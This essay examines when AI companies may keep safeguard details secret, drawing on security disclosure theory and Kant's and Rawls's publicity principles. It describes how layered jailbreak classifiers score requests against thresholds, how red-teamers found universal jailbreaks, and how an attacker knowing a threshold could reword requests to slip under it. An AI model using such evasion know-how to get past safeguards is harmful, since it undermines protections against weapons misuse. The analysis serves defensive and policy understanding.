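# Secrecy in AI safeguards: protecting a defence versus hiding a harm people would reject

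## What AI safeguards keep secret, and from whom

An AI safeguard is a measure in or around an AI system that limits misuse or harm, such as a filter, a refusal or a switch to a weaker model. The companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use safeguards to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar projects. They publish much about how these safeguards work but withhold some details, because someone who knew exactly how a filter works could get past it more easily.

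Banks keep their fraud checks secret in much the same way, and few people object. But the usual reason for this secrecy, that the measure would not work if people knew about it, can also be given for measures that harm the people kept uninformed. A company could secretly give some customers worse answers and offer the same reason for not telling them. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a safeguard works, which parts of it a company can hide, and whom the company keeps uninformed.

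### How a safeguard handles a request

Most such safeguards are built around a classifier, a program that scores a request or an answer for danger, and they act when the score exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains its classifiers on artificial examples it generates from written rules. Under those rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not help anyone make Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

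Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out how Anthropic's system for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gets from a request to a decision:

1. While the model writes its answer, a small program called a probe reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each piece of text) and turns them into a running score. The score averages over recent text, so a single odd word does not set it off.
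2. If the score stays under a first threshold, the answer goes out as usual. If it rises above, the system passes the exchange to a larger and more expensive classifier, itself a language model.
3. The larger classifier processes the request and the answer together. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless until one reads the request, in which the attacker has set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents.
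4. The system combines the two results into a final score: 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score. If the final score is too high, the system stops the answer.

Engineers choose a refusal rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to match it. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues ran a classifier on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and picked the threshold at which it flagged 0.1% of them. They then ran the finished system for a month as a shadow deployment, in which it scored live requests without controlling the replies. Out of every million queries, about 55,000 went on to a larger classifier and about 500 scored high enough for a refusal.

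Anthropic describes those 500 as harmless queries in its summary of the work. They are false positives, or harmless requests that the safeguard treats as harmful. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so whoever sets it also decides how much to inconvenience innocent users for the sake of security.

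Anthropic leaned heavily towards blocking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. At launch, Anthropic said that at least one of the new safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. It kept what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier stops even though they are very likely harmless. Anthropic chose to impose the burden of these false positives, and the users who bear it are among the affected people, meaning those whom a safeguard burdens, including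 innocent users and third parties, as distinct from the attackers it targets.

Once a score crosses the threshold, the system commonly refuses, falls back to a weaker model, or sends the case to a human reviewer. Fable 5, for example, hands flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological skill to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, followed by a slower model that compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors can go to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person. OpenAI may then suspend the account or move it to a stricter setting in which the model refuses more kinds of requests.

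### Red-teaming and system cards

Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, which means hiring or inviting people to attack them. The most valuable red-team finding, or weakness discovered this way, is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a safeguard on most questions in a field. Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find one that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After some 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, one attack worked on more than five of the questions, and none worked on all eight.

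Other tests have gone worse for the defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5 and had a jailbreak that worked for single questions within a few hours. In about two more days, the testers extended it to some tasks with several steps, though they could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. The institute cautioned that these times don't show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because its staff were still adapting their methods to a new kind of test. Still, a company has reason to keep quiet about the weak points of a filter that experts can get around in days.

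These results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. A system card is a safety document that a developer publishes with a model, covering what the model can do, what risks follow and how the developer tested the safeguards. The Fable 5 card runs to more than 300 pages. Readers learn from it that the institute succeeded and roughly how long it took, but not what the testers typed. OpenAI says explicitly that the safeguards section of its Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, whose further details are "not suitable for public disclosure", partly because attackers could use them.

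### Policy, parameter and instance

A company that keeps a safeguard "secret" may be hiding any of three things. The policy is the rule and the reasons for it. The parameters are the technical settings that carry out the rule. An instance is a use of the safeguard on a particular person on a particular occasion.

Companies often publish the policy in detail. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk "dual-use" work, such as penetration testing, which serves both attackers and defenders. They are meant to allow many low-risk dual-use requests and all benign ones, such as debugging, except those that fall within a safety margin and are blocked as well. Anthropic also disclosed that this margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An attacker who reads this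 learns which subjects the company guards, but could have learned most of it from a few refusals.

Parameters include thresholds, the exact training examples and the details of how the stages fit together. Red-team findings also belong in this category, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness, because they show where the settings fail. Some parameters are public. Cunningham and colleagues published the weights 0.55 and 0.45, which are of limited use to anyone who has neither the probe nor the classifier. OpenAI mentions "defined" risk thresholds for accounts but doesn't give their values.

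Whether a safeguard has acted in a particular instance matters most to the user. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that they will see a notice when a fallback happens and that the reply will carry the name of the model that wrote it. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else wrote. Without a notice, that user would have little chance of guessing why the answers had become worse. OpenAI shows a message when an extra check is running, and its page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the message does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. The page also describes how to report a mistaken block, which users can do only if they know that a block took place.

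A company can disclose its policy for a safeguard without telling users when the safeguard is applied. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5's system card described the policy for one of the model's original safeguards, but users could not see when it was applied. Anthropic changed this that same month.

### Four audiences

Details of a safeguard can be kept secret from four groups. Attackers are the people the safeguard exists to stop. Ordinary users have no harmful aim but run into its false positives. Third parties may never use the system but can still be affected by it, such as the residents of a city that a released pathogen would reach, or a patient whose doctor unknowingly relied on a worse answer. Outside reviewers are people the company or a government trusts to inspect what the public cannot see.

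Many people use a language model through an app built by another firm, and the notices then go to that firm. When a Fable classifier blocks a request sent through Anthropic's programming interface, the app's developer receives the reason for the refusal. OpenAI likewise sends its warning emails to the developer's organisation. The developer then largely decides whether the person who typed the request hears anything.

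A company can't easily tell ordinary users a fact while keeping it from attackers, because both sign up through the same page and read the same help articles. Identity checks can let it share more with some professional users, but most people never go through one. A company that wants to keep a threshold secret from attackers will therefore usually keep it from everyone else too.

A company can show reviewers what it keeps from the public, because it can choose who they are. OpenAI worked out three detailed scenarios of a biological attack to test Astra's safeguards, withheld them from the public, and showed them to selected third parties for criticism. It also let four private red-teaming organisations see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary accounts don't show. A good reason not to publish something may therefore not be a reason to keep it from every outsider.

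### Two invented cases

Suppose a company runs a filter against biological weapons. It publishes the rule that its assistant will not help anyone make, strengthen or spread a dangerous pathogen. It also reports how often the filter blocks harmless questions, tells users when it has blocked one of theirs, and provides a complaint form. It does not publish the threshold, the score at which the filter blocks a request, which is 0.80. An attacker who knew the threshold and had trained a similar classifier at home could reword a request until it scored 0.79 before sending it. A biology student whose homework question scores 0.83 loses half an hour. Learning the threshold would give her no new grounds for complaint, because she already knows the rule, the error rate and that the filter blocked her question.

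A second company sells an assistant to businesses at a fixed yearly price. It loses money on small firms that use the assistant heavily, so its engineers build a classifier that recognises these firms' requests and sends them to a weaker model, while telling the firms they are using the stronger one. Nobody outside the company knows. Some of the firms make poor decisions because of poor answers, and others conclude that they need the premium plan. If the firms found out, they would cancel, demand refunds or go to court.

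If asked to disclose what they are hiding, managers at both companies could truthfully reply that it would not work if people knew. At the first company, "people" means attackers, who would get around the filter. This is failure by evasion. At the second, "people" means the customers the scheme harms, who would have good grounds to reject it. This is failure by objection. The first company practises operational secrecy: it withholds details that attackers would use to evade a safeguard it could openly defend. The second has only a secrecy-dependent justification, a defence of a harmful policy that holds only while the affected people do not know the policy.

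The two are easy to confuse because both use the same machinery (a classifier, a threshold, a switch to a weaker model) and an outsider who asks about it gets the same answer. The first company hides one parameter, while the second hides the policy, the parameters and every instance. This difference is a clue, but it isn't conclusive, because hiding a single parameter can also hide a harmful policy. If the first company lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.30, its published rule about pathogens would not change, but the filter might now stop most questions from nurses. The company would still have an honest reason to keep the number from attackers, but its silence would also keep the nurses from learning why the assistant had become useless to them. One way to avoid this is to publish the effect without the number. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it stated that it had deliberately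 launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but did not publish the threshold.

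## Operational secrecy: when hiding a detail adds protection

The first invented company kept its threshold of 0.80 secret and could have defended everything else about its filter in public. It still needs a reason to hide the number. If attackers could find it in an afternoon, hiding it would protect nobody and leave honest users less informed. Cryptographers, and later computer security researchers, have argued since the nineteenth century about when hiding part of a defence makes it stronger, and much of what they worked out applies to AI.

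### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, on how armies should encipher their messages. One of its requirements, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the short secret that unlocks the messages. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used." The principle is practical because an army that loses a cipher machine can change the key in minutes but can't redesign the machine overnight.

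Security researchers have since extended the idea to computer systems, and they use "security by obscurity" as a term of abuse for defences that depend on hiding how they work. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) reviewed this history for AI developers in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*. They concede that hiding helps in a narrow sense, because someone who builds the best protection available and then also conceals its design gives attackers extra work. The principle rules out concealment as the main protection, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish passwords or every detail of a system.

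Hall and colleagues give two reasons against relying on concealment. It creates a false sense of security, because a malicious person may find a flaw that nobody has published. It also tends to produce weaker designs over the years.

An AI safeguard has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. A good key is one of so many possibilities that no computer can try them all, and each user has a different one, so a thief who steals one key can't read everybody's messages. A safeguard's threshold is a single number on a short scale, and the company may use the same number for every customer. The company can, however, replace a threshold without rebuilding the system, as it could a key.

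Kerckhoffs's principle works well in modern encryption because strong public methods exist. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, pointed out in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) that this was not always so. He noted that at some periods the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent, and that hiding the method then made more sense. AI safeguards are closer to that situation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no classifier is perfectly robust, so hiding a detail can add more protection than it would for a well-tested cipher. The company is also more likely to have come to depend on that detail staying hidden.

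### Swire's model

Swire wanted to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the lesson soldiers learned in the Second World War, that loose lips sink ships. In his 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, he begins by sorting disclosures into four cases according to how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

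| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: little depends on the choice |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell those who can use it, with care | Military: keep it secret |

Swire places a secret in the table by looking at five variables: how well the hidden feature works against a first attack, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one, how easily they share what they learn, and how readily the defender can change the defence.

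His standard example of a feature that works on a first attack is a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who has never walked the path will probably fall in, but the pit is much less useful against someone who has walked it before. A secret threshold works similarly against a first-time attacker, who has to guess how a request will score and will often guess wrong.

The number of attacks therefore matters a great deal. An army attacking a walled city risks its soldiers each time, but a hacker can probe a company's network thousands of times from home. Swire reported that US military computers were already under attack more than 10,000 times a month in 2001. Repeated attempts on a classifier also take little effort. If each one succeeds independently with probability *p*, the defence survives (1 − *p*)/*p* attempts on average before the first success. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues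 recorded five serious successes in 569,000 attempts, or about one in 114,000. That rate would be excellent protection against a burglar, who can make only a few attempts, but an attacker can use software to send 114,000 requests.

The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to the way Swire counted attacks. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), he explained that someone looking for flaws in ordinary software works on a private copy. They can run it as often as they like and reset it whenever a trap goes off, and the software's owner never finds out. Aitel made an exception for web applications, one of the few cases where the researcher has to work on a program that somebody else is running. A classifier behind a commercial chatbot is such a case. Every attempt passes through the company's own computers, where the company can count it and suspend the account. Secrecy is therefore worth more for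 a hosted safeguard than for packaged software, and worth much less for a safeguard that the developer ships with a downloadable model.

Safeguards differ most in how much attackers can learn from each attempt. Intruders can find out where a pit is once somebody has fallen in, but a hidden camera can film a hundred of them without any finding out where it is. Swire concluded that surveillance can stay secret long after other defences have lost the benefit of secrecy. A classifier that visibly refuses requests is more like the pit, because its refusals give attackers feedback. Monitoring that users cannot see is more like the camera, and Anthropic uses what it calls offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic also tried to remove the feedback from one of Fable 5's original safeguards, but dropped the idea a day after announcing it.

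Companies can easily misjudge how much attackers learn. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure*, the security writer Adam Shostack warned that defenders who underestimate this variable make bad decisions, such as assuming that an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate. He ranked the variables in his model only as high or low, so two people who disagree about attackers can apply the model to the same safeguard and get opposite answers.

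It is also uncertain how widely attackers share what they learn. Swire gave the example of video games, where players post the solution to a difficult level within days of release and everyone else copies it. But network security experts he interviewed said that knowledge of an attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because less skilled attackers follow a script and give up when a step fails. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) leaves sharing out of its model because it assumes attackers would worry about defenders listening in and fixing the weakness. Anthropic takes sharing into account when it rates jailbreaks. Its draft severity scale for cybersecurity gives the top mark for "discoverability" to a technique that is already public and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

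A hosted safeguard does best on the last variable, the ability to alter the defence. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Outlook, millions of people have to install the repair, and the company can hardly tell all of them without also telling attackers. The operator of a hosted classifier changes it once for everybody. The change also shuts out any other attacker who had found the same weakness, so knowledge of the old version may then be of little use.

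Hiding an AI classifier's threshold protects it for a limited time. Attackers can make many attempts and learn from the refusals, so they will eventually work out a threshold that stays fixed. But the company sees the attempts and can change the threshold, so how long the protection lasts depends on how often it does.

### A public lottery with a secret draw

Swire suggested that defenders could benefit more from changing their defences if they made the changes random. If the pits moved every morning, yesterday's map would be useless and each attack would again be a first attack. A small example from game theory shows how little such a defender has to keep secret.

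Suppose an inspector guards two channels into a harbour, equally valuable to smugglers, and can check only one at a time. If she always checks the north channel and the smugglers know it, they all take the south channel and get through. Now suppose she announces that she will toss a fair coin before each crossing and check north on heads and south on tails, and keeps only the result secret. A smuggler who has read the announcement has a one in two chance of meeting her on either route, so she stops half of the attempts on average.

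The coin has to be fair. If she checks north with probability *p*, a smuggler gets through with probability 1 − *p* in the north and *p* in the south, and will choose the channel with the better odds. Those odds are lowest when *p* = 1/2. Since she picked this value on the assumption that smugglers know it, publishing it doesn't help them. The same reasoning applies when the channels are unequal. If the north channel is worth three times as much to smugglers, she should check it three times out of four, which makes both channels equally attractive to them, and she can safely publish that number too.

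She could instead secretly pick one channel and stick with it, which also stops the first attempt half the time. After that, smugglers who share what they learn know which channel is safe. The secret fixed choice therefore stops an average of 0.5 attempts out of ten, while the public lottery stops an average of five.

This is Kerckhoffs's principle again, with the draw as the secret key. The policy is public, so a merchant who thinks the searches are unfair can find out how often they happen and complain. An AI company could likewise announce that it sends one conversation in a hundred to closer review and keep secret only which ones it picks.

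Random checks are a poor defence on their own when getting caught carries no penalty. A smuggler with a 1/2 chance of getting through on each try has a 7/8 chance of getting through at least once in three tries. The checks work better if getting caught has consequences, such as a smuggler losing the boat or an AI user losing the account.

### What each detail is worth to an attacker

Companies tend to defend secrecy for their safeguards as a whole, but some details would help an attacker more than others, or for longer.

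The general design of a classifier helps attackers least. Cunningham and colleagues published how their stages fit together, how they trained the probe and roughly how large the first-stage classifier was compared with the second. Other developers can copy this design. An attacker learns what kind of obstacle to expect, but still has to get past it. The trained classifier itself would help an attacker more, because anyone with a copy could experiment in private with no account to lose, like Aitel's software researcher. Keeping it secret is useful for as long as the company uses the classifier, and probably somewhat longer, because a successor trained on similar examples is likely to share some of its weaknesses.

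A threshold is of little use to an attacker without the scores it applies to. Cunningham and colleagues even published how they chose theirs for several experiments. An attacker who can see or imitate the scores gains more from knowing the threshold, as in the case of the company with the 0.80 threshold. But an attacker can also estimate the limit roughly from ordinary refusals, and the number goes out of date when the company retrains the classifier, because the same score then means something different. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, the threshold it had used in June was of little current use. There is therefore a modest case for keeping the threshold secret, and it applies only to the current setting.

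Red-team findings are the most dangerous details to disclose, because each one describes a way in that somebody has already tested. Software security researchers have long dealt with an equivalent problem. One option is full disclosure to everyone at once. The other is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, the developer repairs the flaw, and the details are published after a delay. Hall and colleagues report that most of the field now favours some graded process of this kind and thinks the details should eventually be published.

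The evidence on software flaws supports the delay. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full and limited disclosure of flaws. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and reach more targets, though it did not change the total number of attacks. The delay hardly hinders researchers, because an academic can test a new defensive tool just as well on a month-old attack as on a fresh one, as Shostack + Friends (2005) noted.

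Once the developer has fixed a weakness, there is much less reason to hide it. That point should come sooner with a hosted classifier than with packaged software, because no customers are left running the old version. Cunningham and colleagues followed roughly this order when they found two families of attack that worked on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, built a new system to deal with them, and then published descriptions of both, with examples.

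There are exceptions. A repair may be partial, or the same technique may work on another company's model, in which case that company needs a private warning first. Anthropic also recognises that some jailbreaks may exploit something fundamental in a model and take a long time to fix. A company can reasonably keep these secret for longer, but it should be able to say what it is waiting for. It can also disclose that a weakness exists without publishing the method. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they reported that expert attackers outside their bounty programme had used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the system.

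### How well the classifiers hold up

Anthropic's published results give some idea of how much protection the classifiers themselves provide. According to Anthropic, its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests in early 2025. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and blocked an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Outsiders found one universal jailbreak in a public contest.

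In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that worked on more than five of their eight weapons questions. An attack worked on a question if the resulting answer met at least half as many marking criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
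| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version with a probe (January 2026) | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between one and two weaknesses on average, so finding one in the fourth system is only weak evidence that it is better. The questions and bounties also changed between tests.

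Jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards may also make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could develop techniques that reduce accuracy less.

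*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the newest figure, which covers a single jailbreak technique. After the jailbreak prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026 with an added classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure is not comparable with the 4.4%, which covered many kinds of attack, but it shows how quickly a company can repair a known weakness.

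None of these tests compared the same classifier with its details hidden and with its details known, so we can't tell from them how much the secrecy contributed. They do show that Anthropic improved its results by changing the design and then published the design, as Kerckhoffs would have recommended.

### What AI developers can learn from computer security

Hall and colleagues draw three lessons for AI. The first is that developers should state precisely what a system does not protect against. Security engineers do this with a threat model, which describes the attackers and attacks a system is meant to withstand. Hall and colleagues find that AI developers have put more effort into describing what their systems guarantee than what they don't. Anthropic's published account of its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 goes some way towards describing such limits by listing activities outside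 the classifiers' scope, including scams, cheating in games and automated scraping of websites. It adds that other classifiers block some of these activities.

Hall and colleagues also recommend that developers welcome outside scrutiny. Software companies once made legal threats against people who reported flaws, but many now pay them. In AI, Hall and colleagues found terms of service that forbid or discourage the research this requires, and developers who had told researchers to remove parts of their findings. They also cite the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if somebody studies it and the developers fix bugs promptly. Anthropic now invites researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for handling such reports.

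Their third lesson is about people who will never read a technical document. Most of us can't evaluate encryption, but we rely on it whenever we type in a card number, because experts have tested the methods in public. Hall and colleagues think AI needs similar arrangements, especially where an employer or a government chooses the system and the people affected can't opt out.

In theory, openness may matter less than either side supposes. The abstract of *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* states that, under quite reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally. For AI classifiers, one thing that breaks this symmetry is central repair, because a company that learns of a flaw can fix it for everyone at once. This is a reason to show flaws to the company early, but not to show them to the public before the repair, when only attackers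 could use them.

### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

Secrecy can harm the organisation that keeps the secret as well as outsiders, because people who don't know a rule still try to satisfy it, and their guesses make their behaviour harder to predict. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) analyses this effect for decisions such as loan applications.

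In their model, each applicant has features *x*, such as income and number of credit cards, and a true status *h*(*x*), which is +1 if the applicant would repay and −1 if not. The bank commits to a rule *f* that approves (+1) or rejects (−1). Applicants can change their features from *x* to *u* at a cost *c*(*x*, *u*), and they choose the *u* that maximises *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*). Approval instead of rejection is worth 2 to them, so they will change only if it costs less than 2. Write Δ<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) for the features an applicant ends up with. The bank's error is the share of applicants it gets wrong after they have adjusted:

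err(*f*, *f*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(Δ<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*))]

If the bank hides *f*, applicants estimate it from what happened to other people. Call their estimate *g*. They now adjust to *g*, while the bank still decides by *f*, so its error becomes err(*f*, *g*) = P[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(Δ<sub>*g*</sub>(*x*))]. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the difference:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

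When it is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

A simple case shows how a small misunderstanding can grow. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and applicants who score above 50 deserve a loan. Anyone can raise their score by just under 10 points with acceptable effort, for example by opening another credit card. The bank knows this and sets the bar at 60. If the bar is public, everyone between 50 and 60 moves up to 60 and gets a loan, while nobody at 50 or below can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

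Now suppose the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 59. The estimate is wrong only for people between 59 and 60, who make up 1% of the population. But everyone between 50 and 59 now moves up to exactly 59, and the bank rejects them. Those between 59 and 60 think they are safe, do nothing, and are rejected too. The bank has turned away 10% of the population, all of whom deserved a loan, so the price of opacity is ten percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues call this larger group the enlargement set, and they prove that the people in it are rejected under secrecy but would have been approved under openness.

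The direction of the mistake matters. If applicants believed the bar was 61, nearly all of them would overshoot and pass, and the bank would wrongly reject only the 1% just above 50, who would think 61 was out of reach. Secrecy can even reduce the bank's errors, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes cancel out flaws in its rule. Ghalme and colleagues found such cases, but in experiments on artificial data and a large set of loan requests, secrecy could also increase errors substantially. It disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer people to learn from.

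Honest users of an AI system adjust in a similar way. A nurse whose question about a drug overdose gets blocked may reword it or explain why she is asking. If she misunderstands what triggers the filter, her reworded question may be blocked too, and the company's filter will then have blocked a legitimate question twice. A colleague who knows other users has learned from them what works.

The result applies only partly to AI safeguards. The model counts every mistake equally, but helping one person make a pathogen is far worse than refusing a thousand nurses. The bank also had a threshold that separated good applicants from bad ones even after both had adjusted to it. If attackers can reword their requests as easily as nurses can, there may be no published threshold that separates the two groups. The finding is therefore a better argument for publishing the rule, with examples of what it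 allows, than for publishing the exact threshold.

### Security reasons and competitive reasons

A company may also keep a detail secret because it would be useful to a competitor. Swire (2006) treated this as a separate motive in a second article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent assessments: whether disclosure helps or hurts security, and whether it helps or hurts the organisation in the market.

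Security and competitive reasons for disclosure can point in different directions. *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons* (Swire, 2005), which announced the article, gives examples that contradict the usual stereotypes. Open-source security experts, who are supposed to favour openness, use hidden firewalls. Makers of proprietary software often disclose a great deal, because large customers insist on it or because they want their product to become a standard. Swire had argued in his 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market test.

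Companies often have both a security reason and a commercial reason to withhold the same detail of an AI safeguard. The examples used to train a classifier could help an attacker look for gaps, and they could save a competitor months of work. Either may be a legitimate reason to withhold them, but only the first concerns safety, and the two don't last equally long. If a company still refuses to discuss a red-team finding two years after repairing the weakness, and no other system has the same weakness, protection from attackers no longer explains the refusal.

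An attacker gains very little from learning whether a filter blocks one harmless question in two thousand or one in twenty, but customers can compare that error rate with a competitor's and decide whether to stay. Security is a good reason for a company to withhold the filter's thresholds, but not its error rate.

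## Justifications that hold only while people do not know

A company that hides its filter's error rate keeps customers from judging whether the filter does them too much harm. The second invented company secretly sends small firms' requests to a weaker model, so those firms don't even know there is anything to judge. Its managers might argue that the scheme holds prices down for everyone else and that the small firms seem satisfied, but the firms are satisfied only because they don't know about it.

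The managers are offering a secrecy-dependent justification. A justification is secrecy-dependent when the policy it defends harms people who don't know about the policy and who would have good grounds to reject it if they found out. A surprise party doesn't meet this definition because it harms nobody, although it depends on secrecy. A secret threshold that harms some users doesn't meet it either if those users would have no good grounds to reject the threshold on learning of it.

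Rulers relied on such justifications long before computers existed. In *The Publicity Principle* (1996), the philosopher David Luban traces the view that governments need "noble lies" (myths that keep citizens loyal) back to Plato. Machiavelli likewise thought a successful prince had to use lies and secrecy. Enlightenment thinkers rejected this view because they believed ordinary citizens could think about politics for themselves, and Immanuel Kant turned that belief into a test.

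### Kant's publicity test

Kant proposed the test in 1795, in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, his essay on ending war between states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) translates it as saying that actions that bear on other people's rights "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity." A maxim is the rule a person acts on, such as "I will break my promises whenever keeping them becomes expensive." Kant reasoned that if announcing my maxim would make everyone oppose it, they must oppose it because it threatens all of them with injustice.

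One of Kant's examples concerns a large state with a small one in the middle of its territory. Suppose the large state announced that it would annex small neighbours whenever it wanted continuous borders. The small states would unite against it early, or other powers would compete for the same territory, and the plan would fail. Kant concluded from this that the maxim is unjust. Similarly, a state that announced it would drop its treaties in an emergency would find no allies.

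The test applies to maxims, so someone can pass it and still keep a particular action secret. The police can openly say that they raid criminal gangs without warning, without publishing the date of the next raid. Similarly, the first invented company can openly state its rule on pathogens and keep the threshold secret. However, Kant never settled how general the description of a maxim may be.

Kant also called the test "only negative". Passing it is necessary for a maxim to be just but not sufficient, because a person with overwhelming power has no need to hide unjust plans. A company whose customers had no alternative could announce that it was giving them a worse model without losing them.

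A more serious weakness of the test is that Kant offered little argument that a plan is unjust because it would fail if announced. His examples show only that some plans would fail this way, and he compared his principle to an axiom that needs no proof. The police raid is a counterexample, because it would fail if the police published the date, yet nobody would call it unjust for that reason. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Singer asked Luban why the mere fact that a maxim would defeat itself in public should count against it morally.

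Luban's answer, which the encyclopedia's entry considers sound, was to look at why the plan fails. Failure is a sign of injustice only if its cause rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Small states that unite against annexation have such grounds, and gang members who run from the police don't. With this change, the test can distinguish between the two companies. Attackers who reword a request to score 0.79 are like the gang members, while small firms that demand refunds are like the small states.

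### Rawls's publicity condition

The American political philosopher John Rawls made a stronger demand. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He sets five formal conditions on their choice. The third, publicity, requires them to assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had all agreed to them.

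Kant asks hypothetically whether someone could announce their maxim and still succeed. Rawls wants people to judge principles on the assumption that everyone openly acknowledges them. For him, it is not enough that everyone understands and follows a principle, because they might do so without this being widely known. Each person must know the principles, know that the others know them, and so on.

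Suppose each small firm discovered the switch to the weaker model on its own, complained, and received a refund in return for silence. Every firm would then know about the scheme but think it was the only victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this general knowledge, as distinct from the mutual knowledge Rawls requires. The difference matters in practice because firms that don't know about each other can't compare evidence or go to court together.

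Rawls also wants people to be able to find out what the principles demand and to check whether others comply. An overall check may be enough. We can tell whether people in a town generally obey the rule against littering without knowing who dropped each can. Similarly, a published error rate lets an AI company's users check a filter's overall performance without knowing its threshold.

Eggleston's *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013) sorts publicity requirements by strictness. The weakest excludes moral theories that could ever require everyone to stop accepting them. A stricter one excludes theories that could require even one person to do so. Rawls's condition is the strictest, since it also requires open and mutual acknowledgement.

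Rawls meant his condition for the basic principles of a society, and applying all of it to every filter a company runs would be excessive. Kant's test, as Luban repaired it, fits a single policy better. But Rawls's point about mutual knowledge is worth keeping wherever people could object effectively only by acting together.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against secrecy-dependent justifications has two premises and a conclusion:

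1. Anyone who imposes a harm on people needs a justification that those people could assess.
2. The justification for this policy would fail if they assessed it, because they would have good grounds to reject it.
3. Therefore, it does not justify the harm to them.

Followers of Kant and Rawls accept the first premise because they see morality as a way for people to justify their conduct to one another. Freeman argues in *The burdens of public justification* that without publicity, moral principles can't play this role among free and equal persons. On this view, a company that hides its reasons from a customer hasn't justified its conduct to that customer, even if it has reasons.

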